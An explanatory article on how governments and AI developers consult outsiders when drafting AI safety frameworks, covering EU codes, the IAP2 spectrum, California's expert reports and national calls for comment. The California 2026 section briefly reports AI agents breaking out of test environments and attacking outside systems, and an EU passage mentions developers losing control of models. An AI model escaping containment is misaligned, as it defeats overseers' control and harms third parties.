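# Public consultation and outside expert input in drafting AI safety frameworks and strategies

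## What it means to consult on an AI safety framework

Governments and AI companies write documents about how they intend to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence, such as its use in making biological weapons or automating attacks on computer networks. Before finalizing the text, many ask for advice from scientists, other companies, campaign groups, or anyone willing to fill in an online form. In a consultation, these outsiders give their views, and the drafter (the person or body writing the text) decides which suggestions to include. This differs from a negotiation, in which the text takes effect only for the parties that agree to it.

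People use "consultation" to mean anything from a short call for written comments to months of joint drafting. How much an outsider can change depends first on the kind of document.

### Safety frameworks, strategies and codes of practice

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, commits the company to tracking biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and to holding back a model that crosses a set threshold until safeguards are in place. An internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Earlier, when deciding which risks to track, the company takes feedback from academics,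 independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate". A framework binds only the company that wrote it, and only as a public promise unless a statute gives it force. The company can also rewrite it, as OpenAI did when it published this second version in April 2025.

A strategy document is a government's published plan for AI. Colombia's science ministry, for example, asked for views on a roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares that consultation with two other national ones. A strategy sets priorities for the government itself and usually creates no legal duties, so the main reason for companies and campaigners to comment is to influence the bills and budgets that may follow.

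The code of practice comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. It is a voluntary text that providers (the Act's word for companies that place an AI model or system on the market) can follow to show that they meet their legal duties. The code binds only its signatories, the companies that have formally accepted it. The legal duties apply whether or not a company signs, which gives the code more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests. For example, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* covers the marking and labelling of synthetic images, audio, video and text. The Commission explains that a company that doesn't sign this code must demonstrate compliance through other means, and that the market surveillance authorities decide whether those means are adequate.

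Until July 2026, the Commission could also approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union, which would have brought it close to a binding rule. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the legal duties it is meant to cover, and publishes the assessment.

### From informing to deciding

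The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), whose members organise public consultations, launched a five-level scale called the Spectrum of Public Participation in 1998. It credits the scale to the practitioners Marty Rozelle, Lewis Michaelson and Doug Sarno. For each level, IAP2 (2022) gives a goal and a promise that the organiser makes to the public. The promise is useful because an outsider can later check whether the organiser kept it.

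| Level | What the organiser promises | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | A developer publishes its finished safety framework |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision | The US government's 2024 call for comment on AI models that anyone can download and run |
| Involve | To work with people so that the options directly reflect their concerns, and to report how the input influenced the decision | The EU AI Office's invitation to companies, campaign groups and academics to take part in drawing up the labelling code |
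| Collaborate | To seek advice on the solutions themselves and adopt it as far as possible | Independent experts prepare the text of the labelling code |
| Empower | To implement what the public decides | None among the documents described above |

Placing real exercises on the scale takes some judgement. "Collaborate" best fits the experts who prepared the labelling code, because they did more than comment on someone else's draft. But they were specialists, while the scale is meant for the general public, and the Commission still assessed the result. The last row has no example because the public doesn't have the final say over any of these kinds of document. That stays with a company's leadership, a government, or the Commission together with the companies that choose to sign.

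"Consult" is the second-lowest level on IAP2's scale, but it requires more than the everyday meaning of the word suggests. An organiser who collects comments and never reports what became of them has not consulted in IAP2's sense. The public calls for comment in Australia, Colombia and the United States fell short of that standard. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials in all three countries did not appear responsive to the comments and created no feedback loop.

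A higher level of participation is not automatically better. IAP2 treats different levels as legitimate depending on the goals, time, resources and degree of public concern. A company that has to decide within days how to contain a newly found weakness in its model can hardly spend a year drafting jointly with outsiders, and they lose little if it says so. Problems arise when an organiser delivers a different level of participation from the one it advertised.

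Practitioners have found the boundaries between levels hard to draw, and the association has been revising the scale. Its summary of the project lists proposals to merge "consult" with "involve" and to treat informing as part of every level. A later set of proposals went to practitioners in a survey that ran until 17 June (IAP2, 2026). *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates*, by a consultant involved in the revision, reports that the association received the final recommendations in late July (Bankhead, 2026). According to Bankhead, they remove "inform" as a level because one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision, and they rename "consult" as "providing input" because the older word carries legal weight in many countries. The association had not adopted the recommendations when she wrote, and the five older names remain in common use.

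The scale does not cover negotiation. Every level assumes an organiser who could decide alone and chooses how much influence to share, whereas in a negotiation no party can bind another without its agreement. Codes of practice fall between these two arrangements. While a code is being drafted, providers and campaign groups both give advice that the drafters can reject. Once it is finished, providers can refuse to sign it, but campaign groups have no comparable power. Providers therefore bargain as well as advise, even when the organiser calls the process consultation.

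### Why drafters ask, and whom they need

The drafter often does not know enough. A company that wants to find out whether its model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen needs a few people who have worked with pathogens, and a thousand comments from people who have not will add little. But relevant knowledge need not be technical. Someone whose welfare claim goes through an automated system may know of failures its engineers have never seen.

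Public acceptance is a different aim, and it requires consulting a wider range of people. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examines 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies, to find out why they recommend that companies involve outsiders when building AI systems. It identifies five expected benefits, two of which are gains in knowledge, namely a better grasp of the social setting and better anticipation of risks. The other three have more to do with legitimacy: a shift of decision-making power, greater understanding and trust, and public scrutiny. The documents concern product design rather than policy writing, but the same hopes recur in both.

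A consultation can gather useful expertise without showing what the public would accept. Of the 73 people who answered Colombia's call, 42 came from academia, which makes the group a reasonable pool of expertise but very weak evidence of what Colombians would accept. Aaronson and Moreno observe more generally that the few people who answer such calls tend to be policy insiders who already have a voice in the capital. To claim public acceptance, a drafter would have to seek out people who do not read government websites.

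The third reason is to get the consent of those who must comply. A voluntary text achieves nothing if no company signs it, so the drafter needs to consult the firms it is meant for, through representatives with the authority to commit them. These firms are few and known in advance. This motive is not among the five benefits that Kallina and colleagues found, perhaps because they left out guidance from companies. When they surveyed 130 AI practitioners, the main reasons for involving anyone were commercial priorities such as customer value and legal compliance.

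These groups overlap awkwardly, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that the text would constrain. Aaronson and Moreno note that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, and who often have a direct interest in whether and how the state regulates it. An engineer's statement that a proposed test is unworkable may be sound technical advice, a negotiating position, or both, and a drafter without its own expertise cannot easily tell which. If that happens often enough, the result is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to govern. Excluding the companies would deprive the drafter of their knowledge and their signatures. A more practical safeguard is to hear from specialists who have no stake in the outcome and to record who gave which advice.

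### What the law requires the drafter to do with the input

In the United States, the duty to consult is strongest for binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make such a rule must publish notice of its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let the public comment before the final rule takes effect. It must then respond to significant comments, roughly those that raise an objection serious enough to require changing the rule or to undermine its reasoning. This process, called notice and comment, requires the agency to give reasons but not to agree with commenters. A court can set aside a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so even a single commenter with a good argument can have some influence on the text.

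A request for information, or RFI, is an open government call for views that carries no legal duty to answer them. Agencies use RFIs when they are still gathering ideas or when the document they plan to write will not be binding. In February 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration issued what was in substance an RFI, although the agency titled it a "request for comment". It asked about the risks and benefits of AI models with openly available weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its behaviour. The agency received 326 comments and had no legal duty to reply to them because it was not proposing a binding rule.

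The two procedures look much alike from outside because both involve a notice in the same journal, a deadline, and a web page for uploading comments. A company or citizen who has taken part in notice and comment may well expect an RFI to end with the same written answers, and be disappointed.

European codes of practice follow a third model. Under *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, must "encourage and facilitate" the drafting of codes for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Office "may invite" all providers of such models and the relevant national authorities to take part. Civil society organisations, industry, academics, independent experts and firms that build on the models "may support the process", but none of these groups has a right to take part. *Recital 116*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is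 just as loosely worded: the Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society and experts, so that codes reflect the state of the art and a diverse set of perspectives.

Article 56 has one clause relevant to how input is treated. The AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, must "aim to ensure" that codes take "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties, including affected persons". A drafter can claim to have weighed an interest without replying to anybody who wrote in about it. The assessment that the Commission must publish deals with whether the code covers the providers' legal duties, not with how input was treated. Nothing in the Article obliges the AI Office to explain why a suggestion disappeared between two drafts, though it may choose to do so and contributors may press it to.

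The same Article also gives providers a reason not to weaken a code too much. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could set common rules itself, and providers would have had less influence over those. The EU's code for general-purpose AI was written under that threat and went through three published drafts before the final version in July 2025.

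### Four questions to put to any process

The label on a process says little about how it works. The answers to four questions say more.

1. Who drafts? At OpenAI it is the company itself, for the labelling code it was independent experts, and for a US rule it is the agency. Whoever holds the pen decides how a suggestion becomes a sentence, or fails to.

2. Who is heard? The list of people the organiser invited matters less than the list of those who turned up, and both need comparing with the purpose. Specialists can supply missing knowledge but cannot stand in for the public, and neither group can sign on a company's behalf.

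3. What was still open when the drafter asked? An RFI usually comes early, when almost everything is undecided. In notice and comment the agency has already written a proposal, and commenters argue against a text that its authors have reasons to defend. Contributors to a European code can dispute how a provider should assess the gravest risks of its models, but the legislators have already settled that it must.

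4. What must the drafter answer? In notice and comment, the significant objections. For an RFI or a code under Article 56 the law requires no reply to contributors, and a developer that consults on its own framework ordinarily owes outsiders only what it has promised them. Influence and accountability can therefore pull apart: the early, open-ended calls in which an outsider could change most are often the ones in which nobody has to explain what happened to the advice.

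## How expert groups are chosen and what they are allowed to decide

An expert group is made up of named outsiders whom a government or company (the sponsor) appoints to write a text or advise on it. Some groups write the whole document and others only comment on a civil servant's draft, so a group's title is a poor guide to its power. That power depends mostly on a few choices the sponsor usually makes before the first meeting.

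### The choices a sponsor makes

The sponsor first decides who picks the members. Governor Gavin Newsom of California chose the three leaders of his 2025 group by name. The European Commission chose the scientific panel that now advises it from people who answered an open call. For the *International AI Safety Report*, a recurring review of research on advanced AI, governments nominate an advisory panel. Choosing by name is quick but lets the sponsor avoid awkward people. An open call can turn up specialists the sponsor has never heard of, although the sponsor still makes the final choice. A government may trust the result more if it nominated a panel member, but that member may feel answerable to it.

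Members of an expert group may have conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in an AI company, taking research funding from one, or hoping to work for one later. Declaring these ties informs readers but doesn't remove the conflicts. It also matters whether members serve in a personal capacity or represent an employer, because readers expect a company's representative to defend the company but may assume that a professor with a consulting contract is neutral.

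Members who write the text have more influence than those who only comment on it, but they need a way to settle disagreements. They can vote, let a chair decide, publish dissenting views, or keep rewriting until nobody objects. The last method favours vague wording, because each side finds less in it to object to.

The sponsor decides whether it may change the text. Even if it promises not to, it still sets the question and the deadline, often supplies the staff, and chooses afterwards whether to act on the advice.

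### The EU's High-Level Expert Group and its "red lines"

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, after an open call. It asked them for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The members came from universities, campaign groups and industry, including Google, IBM, SAP and the online clothes retailer Zalando. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. The members published draft guidelines in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 contributors, and delivered the final text in April 2019.

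One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the result as it came out. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), published in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he argued that industry was using ethical debate to delay regulation. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control.

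According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä gently asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on dropping the term "red lines". He blamed the makeup of the group, which by his count had only four ethicists.

This is one participant's account of closed meetings, but the published text supports part of it. The guidelines discuss autonomous weapons and citizen scoring as "critical concerns" but leave out the proposed prohibitions. A note states that members support the overall framework without necessarily agreeing with every statement. This allowed 52 people to support one document, but readers cannot tell who objected to what.

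Defenders of the guidelines have mostly pointed to their purpose, which was to complement law. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who coordinated the group's work, described them in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as one part of a wider approach in which law would have its own role. The guidelines state that they do not substitute for regulation. In June 2019 the group's policy recommendations called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, and the AI Act later prohibited certain forms of social scoring.

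This record is evidence against the charge that the group's work would keep regulation away, but it doesn't resolve Metzinger's complaint about how the wording changed. By his account, the Commission never had to remove the red lines, because the people it appointed removed them. Metzinger still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, and he accepted that anyone who wants industry to follow ethical rules has to involve it from the start.

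### California's working group of 2025

California's group began in September 2024, when Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 and asked three people to recommend safeguards: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the bill would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for their systems.

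*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, "frontier" models being the most capable of their time. The group's leaders wrote it with scholars from their institutions, who acted in their own capacity. The report lists 24 reviewers of the draft, none of them as working for an AI developer. Listed affiliations can omit other ties, though. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, is listed under Stanford, but she was also running World Labs, an AI company she had co-founded in 2024.

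In March 2025 the group published its draft with an online feedback form. It received over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final report of June 2025 summarizes the criticisms and lists the changes section by section, so readers can compare the two.

| What commenters raised | What the final report did |
|---|---|
| Disclosure rules should have a clear purpose | Stressed that transparency works best when it is purposeful and leads to action |
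| The discussion of whistleblowers needed more detail | Added a reference to protections for people who are not employees |
| Key terms for reporting harmful incidents lacked precise definitions | Put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition |
| Commenters disagreed on whether the computing power used in training should determine which models the rules cover | Strengthened its case against relying on computing power alone |
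| AI companies cooperate more than the tobacco and fossil fuel firms in the report's case studies | Said more about positive incentives, but kept case studies from consumer products and energy |

The pairs fit well, but they do not prove that a particular comment caused a particular edit. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the revisions jointly to feedback, further review and the rapid pace of change in AI, and acknowledge that the group still disagreed with many of the critiques. Pasadena Now's *Newsom’s New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025) noted that the final report's emphasis on whistleblower protections and independent audits mirrored the draft. The comments seem to have sharpened the argument without changing its direction. Still, contributors could see roughly what happened to their advice, which is more than Aaronson and Moreno found in the national consultations they studied.

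Newsom's influence is easier to see in the report's scope than in its wording. The group interpreted his request for itself, took no position on any bill, and set aside subjects such as jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. A critic in Tech Policy Press complained that the report did not substantively discuss legal liability for AI companies. The critic also argued that publishing it more than halfway through the year's legislative cycle would probably stall liability bills until at least 2026.

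In July 2025 State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written the vetoed bill, added transparency requirements to his new Senate Bill 53, citing the recommendations in the group's report. Newsom signed the bill that September, and the office of the Governor of California (2026) has since credited the report with helping to bring the law about. Wiener had introduced the bill before the group finished, so the report cannot be the only reason for the law. Its main contribution may have been political, because it allowed Newsom, who had rejected a stronger bill, to sign one that followed the advice of his own experts.

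### Who prepared California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom turned to experts again in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. His executive order of 18 September directed the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. On 23 September he named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

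Accounts of who prepared the resulting report differ. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* attributes the recommendations to the expert panel. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with the four experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The governor's office commissioned the work, so its account is the better guide to formal responsibility, though the four experts may have supplied much of the substance.

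The governor's office also said that the group would engage with leading technical researchers on AI safety. It did not describe a comment round like the one in 2025, and the two-month timetable left little time for one. Members of the public gave their views through Engaged California, a separate state programme. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants in the programme strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm. The governor's office said that these views would help guide policy, but that does not show that anyone used them in the November report.

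The 2025 group took about nine months to produce general principles. L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) noted that the 2026 report ran to 85 pages and took two months. The report's proposals were far more specific and included having the state license auditors, order emergency shutdowns, and require companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

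Outsiders therefore had less opportunity to comment on the text that would place heavier duties on companies. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) includes praise from campaign groups and policy specialists, but this does not make up for the reduced opportunity to comment, because the praise came after publication and from the governor's office. Outsiders will have another chance to object if legislators turn the recommendations into bills.

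### The International AI Safety Report

Governments and companies can review the text of the *International AI Safety Report*, but its writers make the final decision. The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the series, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel.

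More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of that panel. The report's list of nominators includes China, India, the EU and the United Nations, but not the United States. Panel members gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it. A government could object to a finding through its nominee but could not stop the writers from publishing it. By contrast, governments approve the policy summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which gives them a stake in the wording and a chance to weaken it.

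The writers have discretion over the report's content, but no government has to endorse the findings, and the report makes no policy recommendations. This discretion does not rule out influence by a sponsor, since the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped to run the secretariat. The second edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to extensive consultation.

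Eighteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the draft on behalf of industry. About 30 reviewed it for civil society, but that list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies, so anyone checking the balance of such a group has to look at its members as well as the category labels. The lists also don't show which comments the writers accepted. The writers promised to use feedback "where appropriate", whereas California's list of changes lets readers check at least some of the result.

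### The EU's two standing bodies

The groups described so far each worked towards a single document or edition. The European Commission now has two standing bodies that advise on how to apply the AI Act. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their members, who serve two-year terms, on 1 June 2026.

| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
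| Size | 60 experts | 174 experts and organisations |
| Who takes part | Mostly academics, in a personal capacity | Companies, trade associations, civil society and academia |
| Main subjects | General-purpose AI models and their gravest risks | Technical standards and practical problems in applying the Act |
| Leadership | Members nominated a chair and a vice-chair | Members elected one commercial and one non-commercial co-chair |

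Nationality limits who can serve on the EU's scientific panel. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that every EU country must have at least one expert, no country may have more than three, and at least 80% of the members must come from the EU and associated European countries. These quotas spread influence across Europe, though they may exclude a better-qualified fourth candidate from a country with many specialists. Members sign declarations of confidentiality and commitment, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

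Unlike ordinary advisers, the panel can also issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk, even if the model falls below the Act's numerical thresholds. The AI Office still decides how to respond. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

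Companies can sit on the Advisory Forum. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* reports that the Commission selected the forum's members from more than 700 applicants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* adds that the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have a permanent role, as do the European standards bodies.

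On 16 November 2026 the Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, to represent non-commercial views. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company, represents commercial views. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that members also adopted rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

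Two co-chairs make it harder for either camp to control the agenda alone. But "commercial" is a broad category, and a small analytics company may want the developers of large models to disclose more than those developers would like. The Forum was still choosing its subjects in November, so there was no advice on them whose effect could be judged. Neither body has the drafting role that the Commission gave to the independent chairs of its code for general-purpose AI.

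### How independent an outside expert can be

Experts whom sponsors call independent still depend on AI developers for much of what they know, although most of those described above do not work for one. Jackson (2025) notes in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that companies do not always share information about their training data, security practices or pre-release tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, said it had received only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024. A professor with no financial ties to the industry may be free to criticise a company's safety tests but may never have seen the results.

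Relying on AI companies for access can also make outside experts dependent on them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Disclosing shares and consulting fees would not necessarily reveal that pressure.

Advisers also go on to work for AI companies. Cuéllar, who helped lead California's 2025 group, had become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer by November 2026, when he welcomed the new recommendations for the company. His move shows that a declaration describes a member's interests on only one date, in a field where companies and governments recruit from the same small group of people. It is not evidence that he favoured Anthropic in 2025.

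Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists all 60 members of the EU's Scientific Panel. At least ten of them also wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and three of those ten, Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, also reviewed California's 2025 draft. Agreement between these bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common, because the shared members may have brought the same assumptions to each.

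These limits are the argument for including company staff, who know which tests a company runs, what its safeguards cost, and where a proposed rule would not work as intended. Outsiders miss such things. Commenters on California's draft report, for example, pointed to recent developments in AI beyond those it covered, though the published summary does not say which commenters worked in industry.

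None of this requires letting companies help decide the final wording. Metzinger's account, if accurate, shows what can happen when people from the affected industry help decide which prohibitions stay in a text. The *International AI Safety Report* draws on companies' knowledge by including them as reviewers. This arrangement would be stronger if companies made their factual claims in writing and the writers published them, with exceptions for security, so that other specialists could challenge them.

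Even then, only someone with access to the models could check the most important claims. California's 2026 report suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who examines them. Expert groups have a similar problem, and a public body with its own access to models could give them evidence that no company had selected.

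## How a public call for comment works and who answers

Unlike an expert group, a public call for comment is open to anyone who hears about it in time and can work out how to answer. Officials influence who responds through decisions that seem administrative, such as how many questions to ask and when to close the call.

Most of the examples below come from the three national calls for comment that Aaronson and Moreno compared. Australia sought comment on a June 2023 discussion paper about safe and responsible AI, Colombia did so on its AI roadmap in January 2024, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so on open model weights in February 2024.

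### The steps of a call

Officials first choose the questions. NTIA asked nine main questions, divided into 52 sub-questions. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) found that most people answered only one or two. A trade association can divide the questions among its lawyers and engineers, while someone writing after work will pick one or give up. Broad questions are easier for lay people, but the answers are harder to turn into policy. Respondents also guess how officials will read their comments. Someone who expects only to be counted among people who "want regulation" may leave out a detailed proposal.

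The government next provides background material. Australia supplied a discussion paper, an overview and links to earlier consultations, though Aaronson and Moreno thought the material assumed some familiarity with AI policy. Colombia released its draft roadmap only two days before the call opened and did not include it in the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. People need to see a draft to identify which paragraphs need changing, rather than only give their opinion of AI.

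Who hears of a call depends on how it is publicized. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, announced the US request at Washington think tanks, and the agency published it in the Federal Register. Colombia's ministry posted its call on its website and social media accounts five days before the deadline, and also invited state bodies to respond. Australia did more, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for about 200. Specialist newsletters such as Uuk's also spread news of calls to people who already follow the subject.

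The length of the comment period affects who can respond. Colombia allowed nine days, the United States 30 days and Australia about nine weeks. A company with a finished position paper can answer within nine days, but a charity whose board must approve every statement or a researcher who needs to collect data first probably cannot.

Officials must also decide how people can submit their views. NTIA accepted comments without names, and 81 of the 241 individuals who commented gave none. Anonymity protects people who fear their employer's reaction, but it hides any stake they have in the outcome. Colombia used an online form with questions about ethnicity, disability and sex. An organiser can use the answers to see which groups are missing, but personal questions may put people off. All three governments relied mainly on websites, which excludes people without internet access.

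The last step is to publish the responses. Australia let people submit responses in confidence and published the others. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page gives the number published as both 447 and 448, out of 510 received. Confidentiality may persuade a company to describe a weakness in its product, but nobody else can challenge what it wrote. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, lists each response to its 2026 consultation on a *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* by date, country, type of organisation and name. Readers can therefore check whether, for example, banks outnumber patients' groups.

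### Who answered in Australia, the United States and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno asked the same five questions about each country:

1. How and when did the government approach its citizens?
2. What material did it give them so that they could offer informed advice?
3. Did it try to reach a broad cross-section of people?
4. Who took part?
5. Did it show that it had used what it received?

The researchers chose these countries partly because each published the comments. They listed all the respondents and grouped them by how each described themselves or their organisation. They then placed each consultation on IAP2's scale of public participation. This method shows who responded, but not what officials said to one another about the comments.

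The table gives their counts, with percentages recalculated from those counts.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses classified | 447 | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
| Firms | 106 (24%) | 30 (9%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities, research bodies and think tanks | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profits | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
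| Business associations | 30 (7%) | 9 (3%) | Not counted separately |
| Government | 5 (1%) | 0 | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 14 (3%) | 4 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

The study's text and tables disagree in several places. For Australia, the text gives 81 anonymous individuals and the table gives 47. Since 81 is also the US figure, someone probably copied it into the wrong paragraph. The text puts Australian business associations at 14.3% of responses, but the table puts them at 6.7% and gives 14.3% for non-profits. Government bodies are 2.69% in the text and 1.3% in the table, but neither figure matches their five responses out of 447, which come to 1.1%. For the United States, NTIA (2024) counted 332 comments, six more than the study.

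A larger problem with Colombia's figures is that the text describes 73 individuals, whereas the table has only one. Both can be right, because the ministry designed its form for individuals and asked them which sector they worked in. A Colombian professor writing on her own behalf would therefore appear under academia, while an American professor doing the same could appear as an individual, so the 1% and the 74% are not comparable.

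Even for one country, counts of the share of submissions from individuals can differ. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* put people writing in a personal capacity at about 20% of submissions, while Aaronson and Moreno put individuals at 36%. The 63 submissions that the department kept private are too few to explain the gap. Even if they all came from organisations, the study's 161 individuals would still make up 32% of the total. The government and the researchers must have classified some people differently, or one of them miscounted.

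Some of the contrast between countries is still real. NTIA's subject was narrow and mattered a lot to programmers who download and modify open models. They could make their case in a paragraph. The anonymous commenters argued strongly for openness. Australia's discussion paper covered the whole economy, which gave insurers, software firms and charities a reason to write.

Aaronson and Moreno also point to Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government unlawfully used automated calculations to claim money back from welfare recipients. A royal commission reported on it while the call was open, which may have made people more willing to comment. In Colombia, the short window and the ministry's reliance on its own channels probably favoured researchers, who had the most reason to follow a science ministry.

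### What the respondents heard back

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the call closed. The ministry wrote that citizens' comments had improved the roadmap, and told Aaronson and Moreno in 2025 that its technical staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. But the final version kept the structure and content of the draft, and the ministry did not mark any changes, so respondents had to rely on its account of what it had done.

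In the United States, Davidson said in a speech six days before the deadline that his agency, NTIA, had "listened to concerns", but he didn't describe them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) quotes dozens of commenters by name in its endnotes, so Aaronson went too far in writing that the final report left out all details of the public response. One endnote quotes more than a dozen commenters on "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds to what closed models and search engines already make possible, and the main text adopts that approach. Still, commenters would have to search the endnotes to find out whether their comments had mattered, and the endnotes are no substitute for a summary of what people asked for and why the agency declined.

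Australia replied to its submissions most fully. Five months after the call closed, the government published an interim response that summarised them and linked the concerns raised to planned measures. The government set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards, after respondents called for specialised oversight. It also replied to points raised by the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual.

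Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless gave Australia the same rating as the other two. On a version of IAP2's scale with two added levels, all three reached "acknowledge" but not "responsive", because none "really took the comments they received and changed policies". Their own account of the Australian expert group seems to conflict with that rating, since an Australian respondent, unlike a Colombian one, could trace at least one demand to a result. They may have discounted the group because it was temporary and only advisory.

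### Open questions or a complete draft

NTIA and Australia asked for views before they had settled a policy, while Colombia asked for comments on a finished draft. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, has used both methods for AI.

In July 2021, NIST asked the public open questions about its planned AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. It then published a concept paper and two full drafts before releasing the final version in January 2023. NIST counted about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. This sequence let outsiders influence the framework's structure before it was decided, and its wording once there was a draft.

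The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) shows what people do with a complete draft. The institute, then part of NIST, wrote this guide for developers whose models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. The draft, also known as NIST AI 800-1, appeared in July 2024, and the comments were mostly about particular passages or gaps:

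- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked for the guide's seven objectives to follow a model's life from training to the aftermath of an incident, in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*.
- The SIIA, a trade association for software companies, wanted practices labelled "aspirational" where no technical guidance for them existed.
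- The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) requested a system for reporting incidents after release and more attention to networks of interacting AI systems.

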